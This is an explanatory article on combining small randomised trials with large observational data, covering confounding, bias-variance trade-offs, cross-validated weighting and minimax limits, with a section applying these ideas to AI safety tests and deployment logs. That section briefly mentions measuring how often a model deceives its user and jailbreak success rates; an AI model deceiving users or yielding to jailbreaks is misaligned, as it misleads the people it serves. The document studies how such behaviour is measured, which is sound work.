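# Combining a small randomised trial with large observational data, and whether the method extends to AI safety evaluation results

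## Why a small trial and a large record give different answers

Researchers can study whether a treatment works with a randomised trial or an observational study. In a trial, they assign the treatment by chance and compare the groups. Trials are expensive, so many are small and their estimates have wide margins of error. In an observational study, researchers use existing records, such as hospital files or insurance claims, which can cover millions of people cheaply. But patients and doctors chose the treatment for their own reasons, so the people who took it may already have differed from those who didn't.

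Methods that use both sources at once are usually called data fusion. One reason to use them is that trial participants can be scarce. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, mention Fabry disease, which is so rare that the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs for it on a mixture of trial results and routine patient data. AI developers seem to be in a similar position, with fairly small sets of safety tests that they designed themselves and very large logs of ordinary use. Whether the tests can legitimately be treated as the trial and the logs as the record depends on what exactly makes a trial trustworthy.

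### The average treatment effect

For any treatment, a person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person, which the statistician Paul Holland named "the fundamental problem of causal inference". In his Nobel lecture, *Causality in Econometrics*, Imbens (2021) describes this as a missing data problem and credits the statistician Donald Rubin with putting potential outcomes at the centre of the subject.

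Averages are easier to reach than individual effects. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in a stated population:

average treatment effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each person to decide who gets the treatment. The coin has no connection with anyone's health, income or motivation, so the treated group is a random draw from the whole, and its average outcome is an unbiased estimate of the average Y(1) for everyone. Likewise, the untreated group's average outcome is an unbiased estimate of the average Y(0). The treated average minus the untreated average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would centre on the true effect if researchers repeated the trial many times, though the estimate from any single trial can still be far from it.

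Without the coin, the difference between the groups contains something extra:

difference between groups = effect on those who took the treatment + gap that would have separated the groups anyway

The second term is the problem. It appears when there is confounding, meaning that something influences both who takes the treatment and what happens to them afterwards.

### Confounding in a workplace wellness programme

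Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, measured confounding directly by running a trial and an observational analysis on the same workforce. They invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to join a study, and 4,834 did. For the trial, they randomly assigned 3,300 of these to a wellness programme with a health screening, an online health questionnaire and weekly activities, and kept the other 1,534 out of it. For the observational analysis, they compared the employees among these 3,300 who completed the screening and questionnaire with those who did not, as an analyst with only company records would.

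| First-year outcome | Trial estimate (standard error) | Participants against non-participants (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending, dollars a month | +52.3 (59.4) | −103.8 (61.9) |
| Campus gym visits, days a year | +0.76 (0.66) | +2.16 (0.43) |
| Ran in a local race, percentage points | −1.1 (1.1) | +2.4 (0.6) |
| Left the job, percentage points | −2.3 (1.7) | −6.3 (1.1) |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The trial found no detectable effect on any of the four outcomes, but an employer who had only the right-hand column would conclude that the programme saves about $100 a month per participant, gets people exercising and keeps them in their jobs.

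The answers differ because healthier people joined the programme and stayed healthy. In the year before it began, the eventual participants spent $1,384 less on medical care than the non-participants and were already more likely to use the gym.

Analysts try to adjust for this problem by comparing people who are alike in whatever the records contain. The figures in the table already include such an adjustment, with controls that Jones and colleagues selected from a large set of earlier characteristics and survey answers. It helped somewhat, shrinking the spending gap from $137 to $104 a month and the gym gap from 3.5 days to 2.2. Adjustment removes the bias completely only if treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption called unconfoundedness. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, stress that such assumptions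 are untestable and that analysts have to defend them with knowledge of the field.

The trial's estimate is imprecise, though, which is why people want to add more data. Its 95% interval for the effect on monthly spending runs from a saving of about $64 to an extra cost of about $169. The observational estimate, a saving of about $104, lies well outside that range, but an employer who wanted to know whether the programme saves $30 a month would learn almost nothing from the trial.

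More observational data would make the analyst more confident in the same wrong estimate. With a hundred times as many employees in the right-hand column, the standard error on gym visits would fall from 0.43 to about 0.04, but the estimate would stay near 2.2 as long as healthier people kept joining.

Something similar happened with influenza vaccination. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. In the influenza season, the vaccinated had a 44% lower risk of death than the unvaccinated (95% interval 39% to 48%). Before the season, when the vaccine had little influenza to prevent, their risk was 61% lower. The vaccinated were healthier to begin with, and the difference in risk before the season was large enough to account for all of the difference during it. Adjusting for the diagnoses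 in their medical records made the apparent benefit larger. These results don't show that the vaccine is useless. CIDRAP's *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors* describes a placebo-controlled trial in the Netherlands that found 50% fewer confirmed influenza cases among the vaccinated, though only 23% fewer among those over 70.

### Variance and squared bias

A standard way to score an estimate is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. It splits exactly into two parts:

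mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance is the scatter in estimates that comes from chance, and it halves when the sample size doubles. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, which does not depend on sample size.

Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 10 across people. The difference between two group averages then has a variance of 100/n + 100/n, where n is the number of people in each group.

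| Data | People per group | Variance | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Larger trial | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Record, mild confounding | 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Record, mild confounding | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 1 | 1.0002 |
| Record, strong confounding | 10,000 | 0.02 | 3 | 9.02 |

Increasing the record from 10,000 people to a million barely reduces its error, because nearly all of the error was already bias. The mildly confounded record still has a smaller error than the small trial (1.02 against 2). An estimate with a small bias that is known to be stable can be more useful than one that is right on average but varies widely. The same record has a larger error than the larger trial, so its usefulness depends on how its bias compares with the noise in the particular trial.

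In practice, nobody knows the bias. It can be estimated by subtracting the trial's answer from the record's, but that difference contains all the noise of the trial. In the mild case above, where the true bias is 1, the observed difference would fall between about −1.8 and +3.8 in 95% of repetitions, so an analyst who saw a difference of zero could not safely conclude that the record was sound. Small trials most need the extra data, but they also give the least precise estimates of its bias. Methods for combining the two sources try to work despite this uncertainty. For example, *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out parts of the trial to set a weight λ between 0 (trial only) and 1 (record only).

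### A sound comparison in the wrong population

Confounding is a fault in the comparison itself. Randomisation secures internal validity, which means that the comparison is free of such faults. A study with internal validity can still mislead if the people in it differ from the people the decision is about, in which case it lacks external validity.

Qiu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for the Integration of Clinical Trials and Real-World Data*, illustrate this with DEVOTE, a trial that compared the cardiovascular safety of two insulins and focused on people at high cardiovascular risk. They consider the possibility that chronic kidney disease is more common among eligible patients in ordinary practice than among those who enrolled, and that kidney function changes how the two drugs compare. To take an invented example, if a treatment prevents 10 strokes a year per 1,000 patients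 with kidney disease and 2 per 1,000 patients without it, a trial in which 20% of patients have kidney disease will find an average of 3.6 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients. In a clinic where half the patients have kidney disease, the average is 6. Each figure is correct for its own group of patients, but a doctor who applied the trial's figure to the clinic would underestimate the benefit by 40%.

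*Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that use the observational sample only for its mix of patients, and reweight the trial to match. In the example, that means giving the trial's kidney patients more weight, so that they make up half the total. The comparison between treated and untreated patients still comes from the randomised data. Reweighting works if someone recorded kidney function and the trial included some kidney patients. It could not have helped with thalidomide, which Cinelli and colleagues give as a failure of external validity. Doctors had prescribed it as a sleep aid, and the birth defects it causes emerged once pregnant women took it.

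When a trial and a record disagree, the size of the disagreement does not identify the cause. An unconfounded record from the clinic above would show an effect of 6 against the trial's 3.6, and an analyst could easily mistake the difference for confounding. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a comparison with the trial can reveal a problem with the observational sample without showing which assumption failed. Both faults can also occur together. According to *Using a Two-Parameter Sensitivity Analysis Framework to Efficiently Combine Randomized and Non-randomized Studies* (2024), a combined analysis can then be more robust than either source alone, but it does not remove the biases.

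The analyst therefore has to decide first which effect to estimate, and in which population. Yang and colleagues take the effect in the trial's own population as their target, and note that other targets are possible with a different check. The choice matters because, if the record is judged against the trial, any peculiarity of the trial's population affects that judgement.

### Effects and rates

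Measuring an effect means comparing two conditions, but many practical questions are only about how common something is, such as what share of adults have had a vaccine or what share of parts are faulty. Such a rate is the mean of a variable that is 1 when the thing occurs and 0 when it does not, and estimating a mean is the simplest case in the statistics of combining data.

Confounding isn't a concern here because nobody is comparing treated with untreated people, but bias in how people or events get into the sample can be just as severe. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the first months of 2021. The largest, which the Delphi research group ran through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. A random sample of that size would be off by about 0.1 percentage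 points by chance. But by the end of May, the survey's estimate of uptake was 70% when the official figure was 53% (Harvard, 2021). A random sample of nine people would have had about the same mean squared error. A much smaller survey by the polling firm Ipsos was very accurate, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*.

### The same two questions about AI systems

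AI developers ask about effects, such as whether a filter reduces the number of harmful answers. They also ask about misbehaviour rates, such as the share of conversations in which a new model will deceive its user.

To answer these questions, developers have controlled safety tests, in which evaluators choose the system's prompts, tasks or attacks, and deployment logs, which record ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), used about 1.3 million logged ChatGPT conversations. Even this large log was a selection, because it excluded, among other things, business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and any conversation with a file attached. The study also needed a grader, a person or model that decides whether a response counts as misbehaviour. It used another language model, whose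 mistakes affect the measured rate of misbehaviour however many conversations it reads.

A controlled test is small, careful and deliberate, like a trial, but it is not necessarily randomised. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two imaginary results. One is a medical trial with survival rates of 65% and 40%, and the other is a test of two jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its restrictions) with success rates of the same size. In the trial, random assignment makes the two groups comparable, and the rates estimate survival in some population of patients. The jailbreak rates depend on which harmful requests the evaluators picked, how they configured the system and who or what judged success. Until the evaluators specify the range of attacks they mean to cover, it is unclear what the percentages estimate.

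How much the lack of randomisation matters depends on the question. When the question is about an effect, evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they can give a model the same prompt twice, once with the filter and once without. This comes close to seeing both potential outcomes, apart from the randomness in the model's replies, so the comparison can be sound *for those prompts* without randomisation.

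The choice of prompts can, however, badly bias an estimated rate. Williams and colleagues describe the usual tests before release as mixtures of prompts that evaluators select because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. For example, if a model misbehaves on 30% of such prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and one prompt in 10,000 in real use is of the difficult kind, its overall misbehaviour rate is 0.013%. The test figure is then more than 2,000 times too high. Adding more difficult prompts would make that figure more precise but would not remove the bias. The usual roles are nearly reversed here, since the small, carefully controlled source has the large bias and the log of real use is much closer to the population in question. But before release, the log contains only the behaviour of earlier models.

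## How cross-validation sets the weight

Whether the target quantity is an effect or a rate, the simplest way to use both sources is a weighted average. Suppose an analyst wants the mean outcome of untreated people in the trial's population. The trial supplies one figure, the record supplies another, and the analyst combines them:

combined estimate = (1 − λ) × trial mean + λ × observational mean

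Pooling everyone into one data set also sets a value of λ. With 100 people in the trial and 10,000 in the observational record, that value is 0.99, however biased the record is. Yang and colleagues instead choose λ by testing candidate values on held-out parts of the trial. To judge whether this works, it helps to know which λ an analyst would choose if they knew the bias.

### The best weight for a known bias

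Let v be the variance of the trial mean, w the variance of the observational mean and b the bias of the observational mean. Assume that the two samples are independent, with nobody in both. The trial mean has no bias, so the combined estimate has a bias of λb. Its variance is (1 − λ)²v + λ²w. Adding the variance to the squared bias gives

mean squared error = (1 − λ)² v + λ² (w + b²)

As λ rises from 0, the trial's noise counts for less and the record's faults count for more. The error is smallest where these two changes balance, which is where the slope of the formula is zero:

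−2(1 − λ) v + 2λ (w + b²) = 0

Solving for λ gives

best λ = v / (v + w + b²)

The best weight λ is the trial variance v divided by the sum of v, the observational variance w and the squared bias b². It rises as the trial gets noisier and falls as the bias grows. With a very large observational dataset, w is almost zero, so the best λ depends almost entirely on how v compares with b². If the trial is also very large, v is almost zero too, and the best λ is close to 0 unless the bias is negligible.

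Putting the best λ back into the error formula gives a simple result:

error at the best λ = (1 − best λ) × v

The best λ is therefore also the fraction of the trial's error that an ideal combination would remove. In *Data enriched linear regression*, Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) express the same gain as extra participants. If individual outcomes in the trial have variance σ² and the observational estimate has bias b, even unlimited observational data adds the equivalent of at most σ²/b² people to the trial. With σ = 1 and b = 0.1, that is 100 people. Combining mainly helps small trials, because 100 more people would double a trial of 100 but add only 1% to a trial of 10,000.

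The formula changes if the two estimates share data. This happens when an analyst compares a trial's own treated group with untreated people from a survey, because the treated group then appears in both estimates. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the general version, where c is the covariance of the two estimates:

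best λ = (v − c) / (v + w + b² − 2c)

With c = 0 it reduces to the simpler formula.

Since b is unknown in practice, one could replace b² with D², where D is the observed difference between the two means. But noise in D makes D² too large on average, with an expected value of b² + v + w. Suppose the record is very large and unbiased. The best λ is then almost 1, but D² will typically be about as large as v, so the formula will give a λ of about one half. Lin and colleagues note that the substitution gives the observational data too little influence when the bias is low.

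### Splitting the trial

Cross-validation scores each λ by how well the estimate it produces predicts held-out trial data, so the analyst does not have to estimate the bias separately.

1. Split the trial at random into K equal folds, often five. Leave the observational sample whole.
2. Hold out one fold. For each candidate λ between 0 and 1, compute the combined estimate from the other K − 1 folds and all the observational data.
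3. Compute the mean of the held-out fold, and square its distance from the combined estimate.
4. Do the same with every other fold held out in turn, and average the K squared distances for each λ. This average is the score of that λ.
5. Pick the λ with the lowest score, and compute the combined estimate again with the whole trial.

In this invented example, the trial has 100 people, split into five folds of 20, with a standard deviation of 1 between people. The trial mean is 0.50 and the observational mean is 0.70. The table shows the calculation for λ = 0.3.

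| Held-out fold | Its mean | Mean of the other four folds | Combined estimate | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.516 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.513 | 0.569 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.578 | 0.032 |

The average of the last column is 0.0602. The same calculation gives 0.0641 for λ = 0, 0.0619 for λ = 0.5 and 0.0810 for λ = 1. The score is lowest at about λ = 0.3, so the final estimate is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.56.

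Holding out a fold is essential. If the analyst scored each λ against the same trial data used in the estimate, λ = 0 would always score best, because it sets the estimate equal to the trial mean. The held-out data must also come from the trial. Scoring on held-out observational records would favour whichever λ best reproduced those records, including their bias.

When the target is a treatment effect, each fold needs both treated and untreated people. Yang and colleagues split each group separately in their two-group simulations, so that about half of every fold is treated. The analyst then computes the score by comparing the combined estimate of the effect with the effect in the held-out fold. Simple models require little computation. With five folds and 50 candidate values of λ, the analyst fits 250 models and then one more.

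The idea comes from stacking and the super learner, two established ways of using held-out data to weight several prediction models. Yang and colleagues instead used the held-out data to measure the accuracy of the estimated effect, rather than of individual predictions. Chen and colleagues had already described the same K-fold rule for a plain mean in 2013. Their problem came from Google, which had a small panel of consumers selected by probability sampling and a potentially much larger panel of people who had opted in. They wanted to make predictions for the population from which the small panel was drawn.

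Nobody in those panels received a randomised treatment. For a mean or a rate, the method needs only a reference sample that is unbiased for the target quantity. Random assignment is one way to get such a sample when the target is an effect.

### Why the lowest score falls near the best weight

The mean of the held-out fold is itself a noisy measure of the truth, so it may seem a poor judge. But its noise is independent of the combined estimate, because none of the held-out people contributed to that estimate. The expected score therefore splits into two parts:

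expected score = variance of the held-out mean + mean squared error of the combined estimate

The variance of the held-out mean adds the same amount to the score for every λ, so on average the score is lowest at the λ with the smallest error. Cross-validation therefore avoids the problem with D², where the trial's noise looked like bias.

There is one small distortion. During scoring the analyst has only K − 1 of the K folds, so the trial looks slightly noisier than it really is. Its variance is v × K/(K − 1) instead of v, and the expected score is lowest at

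λ = v′ / (v′ + w + b²), where v′ = v × K/(K − 1)

This value is always somewhat higher than the best λ. With five folds, v′ is 25% larger than v, and with ten it is 11% larger. With two folds it is twice as large as v, which can push λ well above its best value. Leaving out one person at a time almost removes the distortion. It takes more computing, but is still quick for a mean.

### A worked example

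If a trial has 100 people and an observational record has 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the trial variance v is 1/100 = 0.01 and the observational variance w is 1/10,000 = 0.0001.

If the bias is 0.1, then b² = 0.01, and

best λ = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.50

The mean squared error falls from 0.01 for the trial alone to about 0.005. With five folds, v′ is 0.0125, so the expected score is lowest at a weight of 0.0125/0.0226 ≈ 0.55. Using 0.55 instead of 0.50 would raise the error by about 1%, because the error curve is flat near its minimum.

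If the bias triples to 0.3, b² rises ninefold to 0.09, and the record is worth about 11 extra participants instead of 100. The best λ drops to about 0.10, and even the ideal combination removes only 10% of the trial's error. With five folds, the expected score is lowest at a λ of about 0.12.

These figures are averages over many hypothetical trials. An analyst has only one trial, and its score curve can reach its lowest point at a quite different weight.

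### How noisy the chosen weight is

The invented data above, with a trial mean of 0.50 and an observational mean of 0.70, could have come from either situation in the worked example. In the first, the truth is 0.60, so the observational mean is 0.1 too high, the trial mean is one standard error too low, and the best λ is 0.50. In the second, the truth is 0.40, so the observational mean is 0.3 too high, the trial mean is one standard error too high, and the best λ is 0.10. Cross-validation gives a λ of 0.3 in both cases because the data are identical. The combined estimate of 0.56 misses the truth by 0.04 in the first situation and by 0.16 in the second, while the trial mean alone misses by 0.10 in both.

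More folds or a finer grid of candidates can't resolve this ambiguity. Oberst and colleagues observe that when the two samples are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity.

For a plain mean, Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the weight around which cross-validation centres when one averages over the possible splits. Written in terms of λ, with s for the standard error of the trial mean, it is

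chosen λ = [s² × K/(K − 1)] / [D² + s²/(K − 1)]

The formula gives a value above 1 whenever D is smaller than s, meaning that the two means differ by less than one standard error of the trial. Yang and colleagues restrict λ to the range from 0 to 1, so in these cases cross-validation puts all the weight on the record. A difference that small is weak evidence for relying on the record alone. In the worked example, a record with a bias of 0.2 would get all the weight in about one trial in six.

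With a bias of 0.1, the chosen λ would be 1 in nearly half of all trials and below 0.3 in many of the others. Few analysts would therefore get a λ close to 0.55, where the average score curve has its minimum. The next table applies the formula to the worked example, with K = 5, and averages the squared error over the possible trial results. Using the trial alone gives an error of 0.010 throughout.

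| True bias | Best λ | λ with lowest expected score | Error at the best λ | Error with the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

At a bias of 0.1, the actual gain over the trial alone is about 15%, far less than the 50% that the best λ would give. At a bias of 0.3, the best λ would give a gain of 10%, but the actual result is a loss of nearly 50%. Much of that loss comes from the occasional trial that happens to agree with the record, which leads the analyst to accept the whole bias. A bias of 1 does almost no harm, because the two means then differ so clearly that λ is always near 0. Moderate biases are dangerous because they are large enough to spoil the estimate but too small for the trial to detect reliably.

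The number of folds affects how much weight the record gets. If the two means differ by two standard errors, five folds give a λ of about 0.29, and leaving out one person at a time gives about 0.25. Chen and colleagues therefore call cross-validation with few folds the more aggressive choice. It gains more when the bias is small and loses more when it isn't.

The random split also adds noise. In an application to a job-training trial, Yang and colleagues split the same data in 5,000 different ways. For one of their models, the estimated effect on yearly earnings averaged $1,161, with a standard deviation of $294 that came entirely from the choice of folds. They report averages over all the splits, which is sensible for anyone using the method because two analysts with the same data and model could otherwise publish noticeably different answers. Averaging does not address the larger problem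 that the trial itself is one random draw.

### From averages to losses

With most real records, the analyst wants to adjust for factors such as age, income and past health, which a weighted average of two means doesn't do. Yang and colleagues therefore restate the method in terms of losses. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits some data, and fitting the model means finding the parameters that minimise it.

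The general method uses two losses. The experimental loss depends only on the causal parameter β, which is the treatment effect, and measures how far β is from the trial's estimate. The observational loss depends on the full set of parameters θ, which includes β along with everything else in the model, and measures how well the model fits the record. For a given λ, the analyst finds the θ that minimises

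(1 − λ) × experimental loss(β) + λ × observational loss(θ)

The cross-validation steps stay the same, except that this minimisation replaces the weighted average. The score still uses only the experimental loss on the held-out fold, so fitting the observational data well doesn't improve a model's score unless its β also agrees with the trial.

For a single mean, the two losses are the squared distances of the estimate from the trial mean and from the observational mean. Minimising their weighted sum gives the weighted average described earlier.

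In the linear case, the model for the record is

outcome = β × treatment + other coefficients × personal characteristics + error

where treatment is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest. The observational loss is the average squared error of the model's predictions. The experimental loss is (β − trial estimate of the effect)². Setting the slope of the weighted sum to zero gives a set of linear equations, which a computer solves directly.

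An advantage of this form is that the two sources only have to share β. The trial can have recorded different characteristics from the observational data, or none, and the other coefficients can differ between the two populations. The analyst can also use whichever estimate best suits the trial, whether a plain difference between groups or one that adjusts for chance imbalances.

The method still assigns a single weight to the whole observational sample. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of methods for adding outside control patients to a trial, groups cross-validated weighting with other techniques that average whole estimates. According to the review, these techniques can't select individual patients, so they may miss gains when only some of the outside patients are comparable. Suppose half of the 10,000 records in the worked example have no bias and the other half have a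 bias of 0.2. Together they have a bias of 0.1, and the best λ halves the trial's error. An analyst who knew which half was unbiased could use only that half and cut the error by about 98%.

### Why λ is not the record's share

In the weighted average, λ = 0.3 means that the record contributes 30% of the final estimate. This isn't true in the linear model, because the same change in β can change the two losses by different amounts. Moving β one unit away from the trial's estimate adds 1 to the experimental loss, but moving it one unit away from the record's estimate usually adds much less to the observational loss. This is because the observational loss is an average over everyone in the record, and the other coefficients can shift to absorb part of the change.

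It is possible to work out the difference exactly. For each value of β, let the other coefficients fit the record as well as they can. The observational loss is then a constant plus q × (β − record's estimate)². Here q is the variance of the treatment variable that the personal characteristics don't explain. Minimising the weighted sum of losses gives

record's share of the final estimate = λq / (1 − λ + λq)

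If the model contains only a constant, q equals p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of people in the record who received the treatment. So q is at most 0.25, and it is very small when treatment is rare.

| λ | Record's share if half are treated | Record's share if 1% are treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 49% |

The job-training application shows how misleading λ can be as a guide to the observational data's influence. With controls from a large national survey and no adjustment for characteristics, the trial estimate was +$1,794 and the observational estimate was −$8,498. The average λ was 0.3. A plain weighted average would have been about −$1,300, but the method's estimate was +$1,740, only about 0.5% of the way from the trial estimate to the observational one. This is close to what the formula predicts, because treated people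 made up about 1% of the observational sample.

A λ of 0.8 in one model can therefore mean less reliance on the record than a λ of 0.5 in another, if treatment is much rarer in the first. To see how much the record matters, an analyst can calculate how far the final estimate is from each of the two separate estimates.

The candidate values of λ must be chosen carefully for the same reason. In their simulations, Yang and colleagues try 50 evenly spaced values. If only 1% of the record were treated, the last two values would correspond to shares of about 32% and 100%, so no share in between would be tried. An analyst could instead space the candidates evenly by share and convert them to λ.

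## What can be proved about combining the two

In the worked example with a trial of 100 people, cross-validation beat the trial alone when the record had a bias of 0 or 0.1, but did worse when the bias was 0.3. A different rule could reduce that shortfall or move it to another bias, but no rule can eliminate it.

### No rule wins at every bias

Oberst and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why. Suppose the "record" is a made-up number, such as 0.7. An estimate that leans towards 0.7 is more accurate than the trial mean if the truth is close to 0.7, and less accurate if it isn't. They cite the statistician Charles Stein's 1956 result that, with normally distributed outcomes and a single number to estimate, any rule that is more accurate than the sample mean for some values of the truth is less accurate for others.

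If the analyst knows nothing about the bias of a very large observational record, the record gives its own mean almost exactly, but the truth could be any distance from that mean. Let R(b) be the mean squared error of a combining rule when the bias is b, divided by that of the trial alone. Either R(b) = 1 for every b, so the rule gains nothing, or R(b) > 1 for some b, so the rule does worse than the trial alone at that bias.

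The trial cannot solve this by revealing the bias, because with independent samples the observed difference between the two means is at least as noisy as the trial mean. Subtracting that difference from the record's mean also achieves nothing:

record mean − (record mean − trial mean) = trial mean

The correction removes the bias but brings back all of the trial's noise. A combining rule can therefore improve on the trial alone only by correcting less than the data suggest, which relies on the bias being small.

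*Efficient estimation and data fusion under general semiparametric restrictions* (Li, 2024) gives a large-sample version of the argument. Without assumptions about the bias, the outcomes in the record cannot improve the precision of any "regular" estimator, which is roughly one whose errors follow the same pattern when the true situation changes very slightly. If the target is the effect in the record's population, the record's mix of patients is useful, but its outcomes still add nothing. Rules that choose λ from the data can do better when the bias is small because they are not regular, but they do worse when the bias is somewhat larger.

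Li also describes assumptions that do improve precision. An analyst might assume that untreated people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome in both sources. A weaker assumption is that the confounding bias is a linear function of those characteristics, so the analyst has to estimate only a few coefficients from the trial. A third is that the observational data include sick people more often than healthy ones but are otherwise representative, which distorts the rates of illness but not the odds ratios. Each assumption relies on outside knowledge about what form the bias can take.

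### What a limit on the bias is worth

The simplest such knowledge is a limit B on the size of the bias. In *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) worked out how much knowing B can help. They use the minimax criterion, which selects the rule with the smallest worst-case error over all biases up to B.

A very crude rule turns out to be nearly the best. If B is at least as large as the trial's standard error s, the analyst ignores the record. If B is smaller, the analyst pools the two sources with λ = v/(v + w), as though the record had no bias at all. Up to constant multiples, the worst error of this rule, and of the best possible rule, is

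vw/(v + w) + min(v, B²)

The first term is the error of pooling two unbiased estimates. The second is the unavoidable error from the possible bias, and it stops growing at v because the analyst can always use the trial alone. Chen, Zhang and Ye proved that no rule can do better than this rate in a model with normally distributed outcomes and an unmeasured confounder.

Pooling has a variance of vw/(v + w) and a squared bias of λ²b², which add up to less than v exactly when b² < v + w. When the observational record is large, w is close to zero, so pooling beats the trial if the bias is smaller than about s, the trial's standard error.

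The next table compares both options with the best λ for each bias. It uses the earlier example of 100 people in the trial and 10,000 in the record, where s is 0.1.

| True bias | Error of the trial alone | Error of pooling | Error at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.0080 |
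| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.0090 |

Always picking the better of the two options would never give more than about twice the error of the best λ, with the largest gap at a bias of 0.1. An all-or-nothing rule can still have an "optimal" rate, because a rate does not include constant factors such as two. But an analyst would care about the difference between an error of 0.0099 and one of 0.0050, because halving the error has the same effect as doubling the size of the trial.

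### Getting close without knowing the limit

Few analysts can name a trustworthy B. Chen, Zhang and Ye therefore propose a rule that does not use one, called anchored thresholding:

1. Subtract the record's mean from the trial's mean.
2. Move this difference towards zero by t of its standard errors, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that.
3. Add what is left to the record's mean.
4. Average the result with the trial's mean, using λ = v/(v + w).

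In the invented data from the previous section, the trial mean was 0.50 and the record's mean was 0.70, so the difference is −0.20. In the paper's simulations, t is half the square root of log n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. With 100 people, this gives t ≈ 1.07. The difference shrinks to −0.09, and the corrected record's mean and the final estimate are both 0.61. Cross-validation gave 0.56 on the same data.

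If t grows like the square root of log n, then with a probability approaching 1, the squared error of this rule is at most a constant times

t² × [vw/(v + w) + min(v, b²)]

This is the error of the rule that is given the limit on the bias, multiplied by a factor that grows like log n. The extra error remains even when the bias is very large and obvious, because the final estimate is then always about t standard errors from the trial mean, in the direction of the record. Its error is therefore about (1 + t²) times that of the trial.

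In the paper's simulations, with about 250 people in the trial and 10,000 in the observational data, anchored thresholding sometimes beat the trial alone and sometimes did worse. In one set-up without hidden confounding, the trial alone had 29 times the error of a rule that knew the bias, while anchored thresholding had 3.6 times. With the strongest confounding, the trial alone was the best choice, and anchored thresholding had 2.3 times its error, close to the formula's prediction of about 2.4. Oberst and colleagues object to the focus on rates because it leaves out constant factors like this one, which can matter a great deal in practice.

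### Why confidence intervals cannot adapt

Chen, Zhang and Ye also construct a confidence interval for cases where the analyst knows B and it is smaller than s. They take the usual interval around the pooled estimate and widen it by B on each side. In the example, the trial's 95% interval is the trial mean plus or minus 0.196. If the bias were known to be at most 0.02, the new interval would be the pooled estimate plus or minus 0.04, about a fifth as wide as the trial's.

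Without such certainty the gain largely disappears. Suppose the analyst wants an interval that is valid for every bias up to B and hopes that it will come out short when the actual bias happens to be tiny. Chen, Zhang and Ye proved that this is impossible in general. For any confidence level above about 60%, the average length of such an interval is at least a constant times

√[vw/(v + w)] + min(s, B)

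This formula does not include the actual bias, so even if the record is unbiased, the interval has to be long enough to allow for the worst bias the analyst has not ruled out. If B is as large as s, no valid interval can be shorter than the trial's by more than a constant factor, however many people are in the record. An improvement of that kind can still be useful. When B is 0.1, the widened pooled interval is plus or minus 0.12, which is 39% shorter than the trial's.

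Two situations show why intervals can't adapt even though estimates can. Suppose the record is very large and has a mean of 0.70. In situation A, the record is unbiased, so the truth is 0.70. In situation B, it is 0.10 too high, so the truth is 0.60. Only the trial can distinguish them, and its mean has a standard error of 0.10. The best test checks whether the trial mean is above or below 0.65, and it is wrong 31% of the time.

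A point estimate of 0.70 is very accurate in situation A. In situation B its squared error is 0.01, which is no worse than the trial's average. Being wrong about the situation doesn't do much harm, because a bias that can't be detected is also fairly small.

A short interval around 0.70 is just as good in situation A, but in situation B it misses the truth. To be valid there, the interval has to include 0.60 in at least 95% of trials. Many of the trial results that occur in situation B also occur in situation A, so the interval has to reach down to 0.60 for those results whichever situation produced them. Mean squared error is an average, so it can stay low despite some bad guesses, but a 95% interval has to include the truth at least 95% of the time at each possible bias.

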